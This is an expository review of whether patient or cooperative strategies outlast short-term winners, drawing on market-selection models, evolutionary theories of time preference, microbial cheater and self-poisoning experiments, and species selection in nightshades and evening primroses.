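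Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which a firm's owners decide how much profit to withdraw and how much to leave in the business. The policy that maximises the expected discounted value of dividends caps the firm's reserves, so the firm eventually meets a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it. Firms that keep more in reserve than is best for their owners have some chance of surviving for ever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms would be of this kind, provided new firms were varied enough to include some.

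### Incomplete markets and growing economies

Real markets lack claims on most outcomes, and this can reverse the result. If optimists bid up an asset's price and no security exists for betting against them, a well-informed trader may sensibly respond by consuming more now and saving less. The optimists then save more and end up with the wealth. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) reports an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which people can hold only money and one risky asset, and a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out of the market. Coury found more generally that when markets are incomplete, a range of beliefs can survive, some of them permanently wrong, whatever the traders' discount factors.

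Growth can also let an impatient saver win out over a patient one, even when markets are complete. The survival index applies when the economy's total output stays within fixed limits. When output grows without limit at rate *g*, the 2008 survey adds a term δ*g* to the index, where δ is lower for savers whose extra consumption loses its value more quickly. For the logarithmic savers above, δ is zero, so growth makes no difference. But if the patient saver has a δ of −2, the impatient saver takes over the economy once growth exceeds about 2.1% a period. This happens because the patient saver expects to be much richer later, when extra consumption will be worth little, and so sees less reason to save now.

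These failures show that the conditions for patience to win are demanding, but not how often real markets fall short of them, because the counterexamples come from economies that theorists designed to produce them. Blume and Easley make the same point about one of their own counterexamples.

### How natural selection might set patience

The market models take each person's discount factor as given. Biologists and economists have asked which discount factor natural selection would produce. The most influential answer is in Rogers's *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994).

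Rogers considers a gene that leads a mother to give up a benefit so that her daughter receives one at the same age, a generation later. The daughter has only a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene, so the later benefit must be twice as large for the gene to break even. In a growing population it must be larger still, because each later birth makes up a smaller fraction of the total. If the interest rate *i* just compensates for a generation of *T* years in a population growing at rate *g*, then

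e^(*iT*) = 2e^(*gT*), which gives *i* = (ln 2)/*T* + *g*

For most of human history *g* was close to zero, so a generation of 28.9 years (the figure for Taiwan in 1906) gives an *i* of 0.693/28.9, or about 2.4% a year. Rogers rounds this to about 2% and considers it a reasonable match for long-term interest rates.

Rogers's model also predicts that young adults discount the future faster than older adults do. It predicts that a 20-year-old woman will discount a benefit five years away by 5.9% a year, but one 20 years away by only 3.2% a year. The most patient household always wins in Ramsey's economy, whereas selection favors an intermediate degree of patience in Rogers's model, because a benefit delayed by a generation goes to children, who each carry only half of a parent's genes.

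Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, point out a problem with the derivation. A 25-year-old mother investing for when her newborn turns 25 would need an interest rate of 2.8% a year, while a 30-year-old investing for when her newborn turns 30 would need only 2.3%. One rate cannot satisfy both. In a blog post that borrows Rogers's title, *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, the economics writer Collins adds that people's measured discount rates are typically above 10%.

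Robson and colleagues start from a simpler rule, in which the discount rate equals the death rate plus the rate of population growth. Death matters because a parent may not live to use a later benefit, and growth matters because a child born earlier can have children sooner. But prehistoric growth was near zero, and hunter-gatherer death rates run from about 1% a year at age 10 to 4% at age 60, which seems too low to explain how impatient people are. Rogers had proposed that sexual reproduction explains the rest, but in Robson and colleagues' later model it may make people more patient. Parents share only half their genes with each child, so selection favours putting more resources into their own survival, and people who live longer have more reason to wait.

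A survey by Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, offers another explanation, based on disasters that strike everyone at once. Suppose women have 0.15 daughters a year between the ages of 15 and 45. If nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year. Actual long-run growth was near zero, so deaths must have offset this growth. Everyday accidents and disease might account for 2 percentage points. A catastrophe that had a 1% chance of striking each year and left 3% of people alive would account for the rest.

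Such catastrophes add only about 1 percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death, but they lower the population's long-run growth by about 3.5 points. They kill the same fraction of patient and impatient families, so they give neither an advantage. Between catastrophes, children born early multiply at close to the full rate, and selection favours discounting at about 5.5% a year. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that a disaster a little less than a million years ago cut the ancestors of modern humans from about 100,000 to about 1,000. One such event makes severe shared disasters plausible, but it does not show that they happened as often as assumed in the calculation.

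Selection has favored much stronger impatience in simulations. In work that the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, announced in 2024, the anthropologist Brian Villmoare and colleagues had simulated organisms choose between a small, dependable early reward and a larger, less dependable later one. They ran the model for thousands of generations and varied the sizes and delays. The population came to choose the later reward only when it was several times as large as the early one, and up to 20 times as large for the longest delays. A later reward that was 50% or even 100% larger was not enough. Almost any uncertainty about the later reward kept the population from choosing it.

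In a growing population, a delayed reward should have to be larger than an immediate one to be worth the same. If the population doubles every season, a reward delayed by three seasons must be eight times as large to break even. The rest of the effect depends on how unreliable the modellers made the future. Villmoare and colleagues mention the western scrub-jay, which stores worms and returns for them. A bird that can count on finding its store may survive a lean winter, so selection can favour waiting when the reward is secure. Villmoare argues that people have been able to make reliable investments only since complex farming societies arose 5,000 to 7,000 years ago, which has left little time for human instincts to adjust.

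### Hanson's case for long views

Robin Hanson accepts that past selection produced mostly short-term behaviour, but he expects further competition to reverse this. *Long Views Are Coming*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes how planning has lengthened. Predators plan the next part of a chase, farmers learned to save grain for the winter, and modern organisations can manage modest plans spanning a few years. He thinks longer plans are still rare because they are harder to make. A nation, firm or religion that learned to make them well would gain on its rivals, and such groups should come to dominate if competition continues for long enough.

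Hanson calls this a "race to the top". Each unit benefits from its own planning, so it need not wait for an agreement with the others. He proposes better incentives for long-range forecasters, since a forecaster may have enjoyed a comfortable career before their fifty-year plan fails. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are one way to reward accuracy. If human managers still cannot look far ahead, he would consider freeing some organisations from close human control and letting competition select among them, though he admits this gives him pause.

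In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, on the same blog, he describes evidence from today's competitors that fits his argument poorly. Financial returns have long exceeded economic growth, so a patient organisation could buy influence over the future cheaply by reinvesting everything, yet few seem to do so. Projects costing more than a billion dollars absorb 8% of world production, and they usually overrun and lose money. Families that become rich often lose their fortunes within three generations. The main exceptions are religions and ideologies, which work hard to teach the young and win converts.

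Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still set people's time preferences, with the discount of a half per generation that Rogers derived. People may be too bad at abstract planning for anyone to trust their long-term plans. Or cultures may be slow to learn, and have found ways to plan ahead in only a few areas so far. He leans towards slow learning, the explanation most favourable to his forecast. But the same facts would also fit a world in which long-term plans never become reliable, and he offers no test to distinguish the two possibilities.

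### What the argument needs

Hanson's mechanism resembles the two-saver model on a larger scale and depends on similar conditions. Patient owners must be able to keep what they save. If the patient saver lost just over 4% of its wealth each year to thieves, taxes or dishonest managers, and the impatient saver did not, the loss would cancel the advantage of a 0.99 discount factor over 0.95. Hanson suggests that cultures have favoured conversion, large families, prestige and war because the gains are harder to steal or mismanage than money. In a fishery without enforceable quotas, a patient fleet cannot save by fishing less, because other fleets can catch the fish it leaves.

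Patience must also pass from one generation of owners or managers to the next. If the periods in the two-saver example are years, the more patient saver's family needs about four generations to reach half the wealth, so a fortune lost within three would not last long enough. Organisations can outlive their founders, but a new chief executive may not share the previous one's priorities. Robson and Robalino show that selection can favour people who adjust their patience to their surroundings. If people do this, children raised in dangerous times may be much less patient than their parents.

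Shared ruin is the most serious gap in these models. Blume and Easley's theorems exclude it by assuming that the economy's total supply of goods never falls below some positive level. Hanson's race to the top doesn't remove the danger either, because a unit that plans carefully for its own future may still impose risks on everyone else. He grants that coordination failures could still lead to bad outcomes after long-term planners have taken over. Patient competitors have more to lose if an agreement breaks down, which should make agreements easier to keep, but they must first reach one before the damage is done.

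Even if patient savers avoid ruin, their advantage may take too long to matter. *Long Views Are Competitive* urges people who care about the distant future to give more attention to competition, but how soon competition favours the patient depends on how much competitors differ in patience. A saver with a discount factor of 0.99, competing against one with a factor of 0.98, needs about 450 periods to go from 1% of the wealth to half. If each period is a year, the same institution would have to protect its savings and keep its habits for all that time.

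## Laboratory experiments with microbes

Bacteria can pass through dozens of generations in a week, so experimenters can follow an early winner until it takes over, dies out or loses to a slower rival. They also control whether the later harm falls on the winner alone or on all the microbes in the vessel. Many of the experiments use what biologists call cheaters, microbes that use a shared good without helping to produce it.

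### Cheaters that need others to survive starvation

When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into tough spores and many of the rest die. The cells coordinate this through chemical signals. Some mutants make too little signal to form many spores on their own. When they are mixed with normal cells, they respond to the normal cells' signals, and a larger fraction of the mutants than of the normal cells become spores.

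Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed three genetically distinct cheaters with a cooperating strain. Each cheater began as 1% of its population. The mixtures then went through five cycles, each with growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation on agar plates.

The outcome depended on the cheater. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's own summary of the experiment, some cheaters coexisted with the cooperator because a cheater's advantage changed with how common it was. Others became so common that spore production crashed. In some crashes the cheater died out and the cooperators survived, while other populations went extinct.

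One mixture recovered unexpectedly after a single mutation restored a cheater's ability to make spores. The resulting strain, which the team named Phoenix, produced more spores than either of the original strains. It displaced the original cooperator, and its cheating parent could not exploit it. Such a recovery was rare. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reports that the whole population died in most of the mixtures.

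However, a population's collapse does not prove that a cheater caused it. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (2005), the same two biologists paired nine natural strains in every combination. All nine formed spores well alone, but in most pairs each strain harmed the other, and some populations died out. To show that a cheater caused a collapse, an experimenter has to show that the cooperators survive without the cheater and that it spreads when present.

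### Cheaters in continuous culture

Researchers can run such a test in a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which fresh medium flows at a constant rate while culture flows out at the same rate. Cells must divide fast enough to replace those that wash away, or the population disappears.

Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, worked out what should happen when cells need a secreted enzyme to digest their food. Cooperators put a fraction *q* of what they eat into growth and the rest into making the enzyme, while cheaters put everything into growth. If *X*₁ is the density of cooperators and *X*₂ that of cheaters, then

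d*X*₁/d*t* = *X*₁(*qF* − *D*)

d*X*₂/d*t* = *X*₂(*F* − *D*)

where *F* is the growth rate that the digested food allows and *D* is the rate of outflow.

If *q* is 0.8, cheaters hold steady when *F* equals *D*, but cooperators then grow at only 0.8*D* and wash out. Cooperators need an *F* of 1.25*D* to hold steady, and at that level cheaters multiply. No food level keeps both types steady, and the ratio of cheaters to cooperators always rises. Eventually too few cooperators remain to supply the enzyme, so the food goes undigested and the cheaters wash out too. Schuster and colleagues proved that both types go extinct however few cheaters there are at the start. Cooperators alone can persist if they begin with enough enzyme or digested food. The proof assumes that the vessel is well mixed, the enzyme is essential and cheating has no hidden disadvantage.

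Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, tried this with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that secretes enzymes to digest protein. It makes the enzymes only in response to a chemical signal that builds up as cells become crowded. The cheater was a mutant that cannot respond to the signal. In a preliminary test in closed flasks, with gelatin as the only food, the cheater barely grew alone. Mixed with cooperators, it rose from 1.0% of the population to 4.3% in 36 hours.

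In the chemostat, a population had to double every 5.8 hours to hold steady. Without any growth, about one cell in ten billion would have remained after eight days. Two runs with cooperators alone settled at an optical density, a measure of cloudiness, of about 0.30. Four mixed runs began with 10% cheaters and had the pump off for about two days, then on for eight. In three of the four, the population fell below the limit of detection, as the theory predicted.

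The remaining run fell to a density of about 0.05 but survived to the end, while the cheaters' share declined. Lynn and colleagues suspect that a faster-growing cooperator had evolved. Adding one to their simulation lowered the cheaters' share, but they did not look for one in the culture. Waite and Shou report a similar result in yeast in *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*. The cooperators started out less fit than the cheaters but quickly took over a fraction of the mixed cultures. Cooperators isolated from those cultures were superior to the cheaters they had lived with.

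The cheaters also evolved. Lynn and colleagues tested nine cheaters from the final samples of the three runs that collapsed, and eight were significantly fitter than the original mutant when grown with cooperators. In the runs without added cheaters, 3% and 5% of cells were unable to make the enzyme by the end. If those cells were cheaters, the theory implies that these cultures would eventually have collapsed too, so their stability over eight days does not show that cooperation would have lasted.

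In the collapsing runs, the cheaters' share levelled off at about 80%. According to the model, this happened because the signal became too weak to switch on enzyme production once the population had thinned. The cooperators then no longer spent resources making the enzyme, so the cheaters lost their advantage. By then neither type could grow fast enough to replace the cells washing out.

This result depends on the outflow. In the simulations, mixed populations always washed out when medium was flowing and never did when it was not. In a closed flask, cheaters can stop a population from growing, but nothing removes the cells. The pump keeps removing cells after their numbers have fallen, and the mathematical models of extinction also required a loss that continues in this way.

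### A population that pollutes itself

A population can also destroy its surroundings without any cheater spreading through it. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a single strain of the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* on glucose. The growing cells released acids that lowered the pH of the medium from neutral to about 4, which the strain cannot survive. After 24 hours the team found no living cells.

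Adding a buffer, which resists changes in acidity, showed that these changes were killing the bacteria. The bacteria always died with little buffer and always survived with ten times as much. At an intermediate level, dense populations died while sparse ones survived. When the team moved a hundredth of a culture with this intermediate level into fresh medium each day, its population rose and fell, because a dense population one day left few survivors for the next.

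Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt also saved the bacteria, as did giving them less sugar. Each kept the population small enough to limit the acid.

To find out how common this is, Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 soil strains and tested 21 that strongly changed the pH. Five died with little buffer but grew with more, and another four grew more slowly with little buffer. The team tested only strains that strongly changed the pH, so these results do not represent soil bacteria in general.

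Ratzke and colleagues speculate that fast glucose use evolved because it benefits each cell even though it harms the population, which would make the die-off a result of evolutionary suicide. The experiment did not test this, because it included no slower, cleaner strain for the polluter to outcompete. Testing the idea would require mixing the two strains and checking whether the polluter's share grew before both died. Several *Burkholderia* species avoid the problem by changing their metabolism in response to crowding signals, and mutants without those signals poison themselves.

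### Slower clones that won

The clearest case of an early leader losing comes from the long-running *E. coli* experiment. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived four clones from frozen samples of one population at generation 500. They called two of the clones eventual winners because they carried mutations that later spread through the whole population, and the other two eventual losers because their lines later died out.

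All four were between 13% and 23% fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that disadvantage had persisted, the eventual winners would have gone extinct in about 350 more generations.

To test whether the eventual winners had simply been lucky, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each clone and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had originally coexisted. The first beneficial mutations to spread helped the eventual winners more, but still left them about 4.5% behind. By the end, their descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than those of the eventual losers. Some still lost to the losers' descendants, so better prospects made success more likely but did not guarantee it.

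Two genes, *topA* and *spoT*, are part of the explanation. *topA* encodes an enzyme that affects how tightly the chromosome is coiled, and so alters the activity of many other genes. Both groups had *topA* mutations, at neighbouring positions in the protein. *spoT* also regulates many genes, and a *spoT* mutation had raised the ancestor's fitness by about 9%. In the replays, *spoT* mutations appeared in six of the 20 clones descended from eventual winners and in none of the 20 descended from eventual losers.

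The team then inserted a *spoT* mutation into a clone from each group. It gave the eventual winner a large benefit and the eventual loser no significant benefit. The mutation had the same effects in ancestral bacteria whose only other mutation was the winners' or the losers' version of *topA*. The losers' version of *topA* had therefore kept them from benefiting from a later *spoT* mutation. Only six of the winners' 20 clones acquired a *spoT* mutation, so other interactions between genes probably contributed to the winners' success. Four sequenced clones from each group had gained almost the same number of mutations (16 and 15), so a higher mutation rate did not contribute.

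The losers' *topA* mutation was less beneficial on its own than the winners' version, so the losers' early lead must have come from other mutations. The winners did not sacrifice present gains for future ones. Their mutations helped at the time and happened to allow better improvements later, and they survived long enough to acquire them.

### Competition between lineages

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made survival depend on future adaptability. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, bacteria had to switch repeatedly between two states. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* cells that produce cellulose form a mat on the surface of still liquid. The mat favours mutants that live in it without making cellulose. Those mutants use up the oxygen below the surface, which favours mat-builders again.

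The team set up four groups of eight lineages. After each growth period, a lineage survived only if it contained cells of the opposite type, and a single such cell founded its next stage. A copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced each lineage that died. *Life cycles fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) had already argued that lineages would probably persist only if successful ones could divide and spread to new vessels.

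The groups met the challenge differently:

| Group | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | Mutation rate rose about 300-fold across the genome |
| B | One short region became highly prone to mutation |
| C | Mutation rate rose about 350-fold across the genome |
| D | All lineages died at the 48th switch |

Group B's solution depended on a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of a gene that controls cellulose production. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven-letter sequence garbles everything after it. This disables the gene and turns cellulose production on. Losing the extra copy turns production off again. Repeated sequences also cause more copying errors, so each added copy makes the next change more likely. With five extra copies, this kind of mutation was about 10,000 times as frequent in that gene as in the ancestor.

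As these switches became common, the share of lineages dying at each transition fell from 26% to 10%. At those rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten transitions would rise from about 5% to 35%.

In a harsher test, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy each, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, which left them unable to make the second, and they all died. Lineages that gained copies also made the first switch, but they could switch again and survived. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies.

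Here, the mutations that led to the mutation-prone region each produced an immediately useful change of state, so cells did not have to sacrifice growth for a future benefit. This avoids the usual objection to selection for evolvability, that a trait useful only later will disappear before it helps. Competition between lineages then favoured those whose useful changes also made the next one easier.

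The experimenters call their design "contrived", and they calculate that all four groups would have died out early if survivors had not replaced failed lineages. Their best evidence that something similar happens in nature is that many disease-causing bacteria have comparable mutation-prone regions, which help them evade repeated attacks by the immune system.

### How populations avoid collapse

Cooperators can evolve ways to suppress cheaters. *MyxoEE-5* summarises an experiment in which Manhes and Velicer put four populations of *Myxococcus* through 20 cycles of growth and starvation with a cheater. The researchers killed the cheater after each cycle and added a fresh supply, so it could not evolve in response. The cooperators evolved to suppress it, and they also suppressed other cheaters they had never met. When mixed with a cheater and their own cooperative ancestor, they protected the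 ancestor.

This policing benefited the populations that did it, which avoids the usual problem of why any individual would punish cheaters when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. But these populations also made fewer spores when no cheater was present, and they could cheat their ancestor. Selection had favoured success against a particular rival, and cooperation was only part of the result.

How the policing works is uncertain. *The Limits of Our Explanation* suggests that the cells release an inhibitory substance, and cites cyanide as a known weapon against cheaters in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. But Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019) refuted the cyanide claim in *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, finding that cheaters grew equally well beside cooperators that made cyanide and cooperators that could not.

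Spatial structure limits cheating by keeping benefits close to the cells that produce them. One of the signals *Myxococcus* needs to make spores works only over short distances. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues link this short range to limits on cheating by mutants that lack the signal (*Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*). A cheater surrounded by other cheaters receives little signal. In a stirred chemostat, by contrast, the enzyme reaches every cell.

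Development can also force cells to contribute. When the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* starves, cells gather and some die to form a stalk that lifts the others, as spores, to where they can disperse. Groups often contain several strains, and each would leave more spores if the others built the stalk. Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, modelled the share of its cells that a strain should put into the stalk as

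½ × (1/*c* − 1/(*br*))

where *b*, *c* and *r* are benefit, cost and relatedness, as in Hamilton's rule. With *N* unrelated strains in equal numbers, *r* is 1/*N*. Experiments with three strains gave the best fit when the benefit was 12 times the cost. On those figures, groups of five strains should build 64% of the best possible stalk, groups of ten only 18%, and groups of 12 or more none.

As strains were added, the real groups built worse stalks and more of their structures fell over, but they never stopped building stalks. Future spore cells release substances that turn cells into stalk, and future stalk cells break those substances down. If too few cells become stalk, the substances accumulate and cause more cells to become stalk.

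Belcher and colleagues tested this with strains that each made up 5% of a group. These strains contributed more to the stalk when the rest of the group consisted of 19 other strains than when it consisted of only one. This fits the mechanism, because a dominant strain builds most of the stalk and leaves little shortage to correct. The feedback probably evolved to correct errors in groups of identical cells, and it limits cheating as a side effect.

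### Which feature decides the outcome

| Experiment | Arrangement | What the types share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiegna and Velicer | Types mixed through each starvation | Signals needed to form spores | Coexistence, crash or extinction |
| Lynn and colleagues | One stirred vessel with constant outflow | An enzyme needed for growth | Three of four mixed runs collapsed |
| Ratzke and colleagues | One strain, well mixed | Acidity that kills all cells | Extinction unless something limited the acid |
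| Belcher and colleagues | Groups of one to 20 strains | A stalk that helps spores disperse | Poorer stalks but no complete collapse |
| Woods and colleagues | Types competing in one population | No essential good made by one type | Slower clones usually overtook |
| Barnett and colleagues | Separate vessels, with failed lineages replaced | Nothing within a vessel that other lineages use | Reliable switchers spread in three of four groups |

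Mixing competing types together is not enough to favour those with a short-term advantage. The *E. coli* clones competed in one population, as the *Pseudomonas* strains did, but the eventual losers did not destroy anything the eventual winners needed, so the slower clones had time to catch up. Populations collapsed when types were mixed and all of them depended on a good that only some produced, or when all of them were exposed to one another's waste.

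Dependence on the shared good therefore seems to determine whether an early winner can ruin its rivals, and mixing determines whether the producers can keep enough of the benefit to survive. Competition between lineages can favor a trait that helps only later, but only if some lineages survive when others fail. All the lineages in Group D died, even though the group had the same competition as the others.

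This comparison combines different species and different kinds of success, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed one feature at a time. A direct test could run many of Lynn and colleagues' chemostats side by side and refill those that collapsed with microbes from those that survived. If cooperation then lasted longer than in isolated chemostats, competition between populations would have caused the difference.

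### What flask experiments cannot show

These experiments show that certain outcomes are possible, but they provide little evidence of how often those outcomes occur in nature. Four mixed chemostats are too few to estimate the rate of collapse reliably, and Lynn and colleagues acknowledge that an initial share of 10% cheaters may have been too high. In soil, a new cheater would usually begin as a single mutant, and neighbouring patches might recolonise any patch it destroyed, which cannot happen in a sealed vessel unless the experimenter supplies neighbouring populations.

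The food used in an experiment can also create the advantage being studied. In *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024) grew two *Myxococcus* cheaters and a cooperator in either rich or poor broth, then mixed and starved them. The cheaters generally gained less, or nothing, if either they or the cooperator had come from poor broth. Both cheaters had evolved during 1,000 generations in rich liquid, where cells had no need to form spores. *Rescue of Social Motility Lost during Evolution of Myxococcus xanthus* (Velicer, Lenski and Kroos, 2002) reports that all 12 populations kept in liquid for 1,000 generations partly or wholly lost the ability to move as a group.

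A cheater's success also depends on which strain it is mixed with. Experimenters usually test a cheater against the strain it came from, but *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that one *Myxococcus* cheater could exploit only a narrow range of natural cooperators. Many of the others harmed it through antagonism that was not specific to cheaters. A cheater that would take over a flask might therefore spread only a short distance through soil before meeting strains it could not exploit.

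## Comparisons of species and the geological record

Laboratory experiments last decades at most, so a trait that took a million years to drive species extinct would look like a success in all of them. To find such traits, biologists compare species that have a trait with relatives that lack it, and ask which have survived longer and split into new species more often. If a trait makes species split more often or die out less often, species that have it should come to outnumber those that don't, which biologists call species selection. It resembles the lineage selection that Barnett and colleagues arranged in the laboratory, except that no experimenter replaces the lineages that die out.

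### Estimating extinction from living species

Most groups have too few fossils for biologists to count directly how many species arose and went extinct. Instead, they build a family tree of the living species from their DNA, date its branches, and infer the rates of speciation and extinction from the tree's shape.

Suppose each species in a group splits at a rate of 0.5 per million years and dies out at a rate of 0.2, so the group grows at a rate of 0.3. A tree of living species contains only branches with living descendants. In its older part, branches accumulate at about 0.3, because most of those that would die out have already done so. Near the present they accumulate at about 0.5, because the newest branches have not had time to die out. Researchers can therefore estimate the extinction rate from this late upturn, provided that it doesn't come from a recent burst of new species.

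A common method for testing traits, called BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction), estimates six rates together. Species with the trait and species without it each have a rate of splitting and a rate of extinction, and the other two are the rates at which lineages gain and lose the trait. As Luke Harmon's textbook *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods learning from trees* explains, a program works back from the living species to the root in tiny steps, computing the probability of the observed tree under a given set of rates and allowing for splits in which one branch left no survivors. It then searches for the rates that make the observed tree most probable.

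### Self-fertilisation in the nightshade family

Many flowering plants are hermaphrodites that reject their own pollen, a barrier called self-incompatibility. Losing this barrier can bring an immediate advantage. A plant that fertilises all its own seeds passes on two copies of its genes through each seed, and can still pass on a third by fertilising a neighbour. A plant that only crosses with others passes on two, one through its own seed and one through its pollen. Selection favours self-fertilisation as long as inbreeding reduces the fitness of the seeds by less than half. A self-fertilising plant can also set seed when pollinators are rare, or when it is the only plant of its kind on an island.

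The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins proposed in 1957 that self-fertilising lineages are evolutionary dead ends, because they have less genetic variation and so adapt poorly when conditions change. *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues, 2010) tested a version of this idea in the nightshades, the family of potatoes, tomatoes and tobacco. According to O'Meara and Beaulieu's summary (2016), lineages that kept the barrier to self-fertilisation diversified much faster, and those that had lost it were more likely to die out than to split into new species. Yet 57% of the species studied had lost it.

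When Harmon refitted the model to 356 nightshade species, he obtained these rates per lineage per unit of time:

| Barrier to self-fertilisation | New species | Extinctions | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.49 | 0.20 | +0.29 |
| Lost | 0.79 | 0.84 | −0.05 |

Species without the barrier split into new species more often, but they go extinct at an even higher rate. A model in which the barrier affects only extinction fits the data almost as well, so the difference in splitting is less certain than the difference in extinction.

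A trait that shrinks the lineages carrying it can still be common if enough new lineages keep acquiring it. Suppose lineages with the barrier grow at a net rate *r*₁, those without it grow at *r*₂, and lineages lose the barrier at rate *q* and never regain it. The share without it then settles at

*q* / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

If *r*₁ is 3% per million years, *r*₂ is −1% and *q* is 2%, half the species end up without the barrier. If *q* rises above 4%, species selection cannot offset the loss, and the share of species that retain the barrier falls towards zero. If the two net growth rates were equal, that share would fall towards zero at any rate of loss.

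Species selection can thus preserve a trait across a family even while individual selection repeatedly eliminates it within species, much as selection between groups can offset selection within them. Species selection does not restore the barrier to self-fertilisation in a species that has lost it. Other species keep the barrier because a self-fertilising mutant cannot spread from one species to another, and the later problems of its descendants do not harm related species.

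### A delayed decline in the evening primroses

Freyman and Höhna (2019), in *Stochastic Character Mapping of State-Dependent Diversification Reveals the Tempo of Evolutionary Decline*, looked for the delay between gain and loss in 292 species of the evening primrose family. Their model also let lineages switch between fast and slow background rates of diversification, to account for unmeasured factors. The rates are per lineage per million years.

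| Background | Barrier | New species | Extinctions | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Kept | 0.65 | 0.10 | +0.55 |
| Fast | Lost | 1.66 | 1.36 | +0.30 |
| Slow | Kept | 0.16 | 0.04 | +0.13 |
| Slow | Lost | 0.12 | 0.35 | −0.23 |

Lineages that had lost the barrier kept gaining species for an average of 1.97 million years before their net growth rate turned negative. Willowherbs, which lost it fairly recently, are producing new species quickly, while fuchsias, which lost it long ago, are in decline. At a net growth rate of −0.23 per million years, a group's expected number of species halves about every three million years.

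The table is better evidence for a long-term cost of losing the barrier than for a short-term advantage. Even on the fast background, lineages that kept the barrier had higher net growth. After the slowdown, lineages without the barrier shrink, while those with it keep growing. The model does not show that losing the barrier causes the slowdown, because plants with and without it move from fast to slow at the same rate.

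### Could the pattern be false?

Goldberg later helped expose a serious weakness in BiSSE, the method used for the nightshades. Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) took real family trees and simulated traits on them that had no effect on diversification, but BiSSE usually indicated an effect anyway. According to *Trait dependent diversification*, a summary of their results, it did so for at least 77% of the traits simulated on the whale family tree. That figure may be unusually high, since dolphins diversified in a sudden burst. Even the length of a species' name appeared to affect diversification in more than 69% of the vertebrate groups tested.

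The standard test can mislead because it compares a model in which diversification rates depend on the trait with one in which rates never vary. Real rates vary for many reasons, so almost any trait that happens to line up with some of the variation will fit better than a constant rate. The risk is especially high for a trait that evolved only once. O'Meara and Beaulieu give the example of the carpel, the structure that encloses a flowering plant's seeds. Flowering plants are far more diverse than their nearest relatives, but anything else that changed on the same branch could be the cause.

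The loss of self-incompatibility is a better candidate, because it has happened many times. Beaulieu and O'Meara also devised a fairer test, which compares the trait with a hidden factor that may vary across the tree. *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification* (Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to 651 nightshade species. On a logarithmic scale where a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence, a model with only a hidden factor scored 41 higher than one with only the breeding system. A model with both scored another 20 higher, so the breeding system still mattered, but something else did too. Self-compatible species in one hidden state even diversified faster than self-incompatible species in the other, and Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues conclude that losing self-incompatibility may not always be a dead end. A rapidly diversifying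 group of mostly self-compatible nightshades in Australasia may partly explain this result.

Louca and Pennell (2020) raised a deeper objection by proving that different histories of speciation and extinction can make the same tree equally probable. An upturn near the present might reflect past extinctions or a recent rise in speciation, and adding more species would not show which. Their proof covers models in which rates change over time in the same way for every lineage. *Potential survival of some, but not all, diversification methods* argues that models with inherited differences between lineages should avoid the problem, but only if they represent those differences correctly. *A class of identifiable phylogenetic birth-death models* (2022) proves that data can distinguish between histories in a restricted set of simpler ones, which helps if the true history was simple.

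Fossils would help to estimate extinction rates. In *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models*, do Rosario Petrucci, May and Heath (2025) simulated groups with known rates and found that trees of living species alone gave extinction estimates close to zero. Adding fossils made the estimates more accurate, but BiSSE still linked diversification to irrelevant traits. A fossil leaf or seed also rarely shows whether the plant could fertilise itself.

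The exact nightshade rates are therefore very uncertain, but the direction of the difference is better supported. It held under the fairer test in two families, and *How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?* reports that researchers have found it in at least four families.

### Asexual reproduction

Asexual females can quickly replace a sexual population because they do not have to produce sons, yet only about one animal species in a thousand reproduces without sex. Most of these species occur alone or in small clusters at the tips of the family tree, with close sexual relatives, which suggests that asexual lineages arise often but seldom last.

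One likely reason is that sex lets offspring combine the undamaged parts of two genomes. Without sex, a line that has lost its last individual free of harmful mutations can regain one only through rare reverse mutations. In 2018, Bast and colleagues found that asexual stick insects had accumulated more harmful mutations than their sexual relatives.

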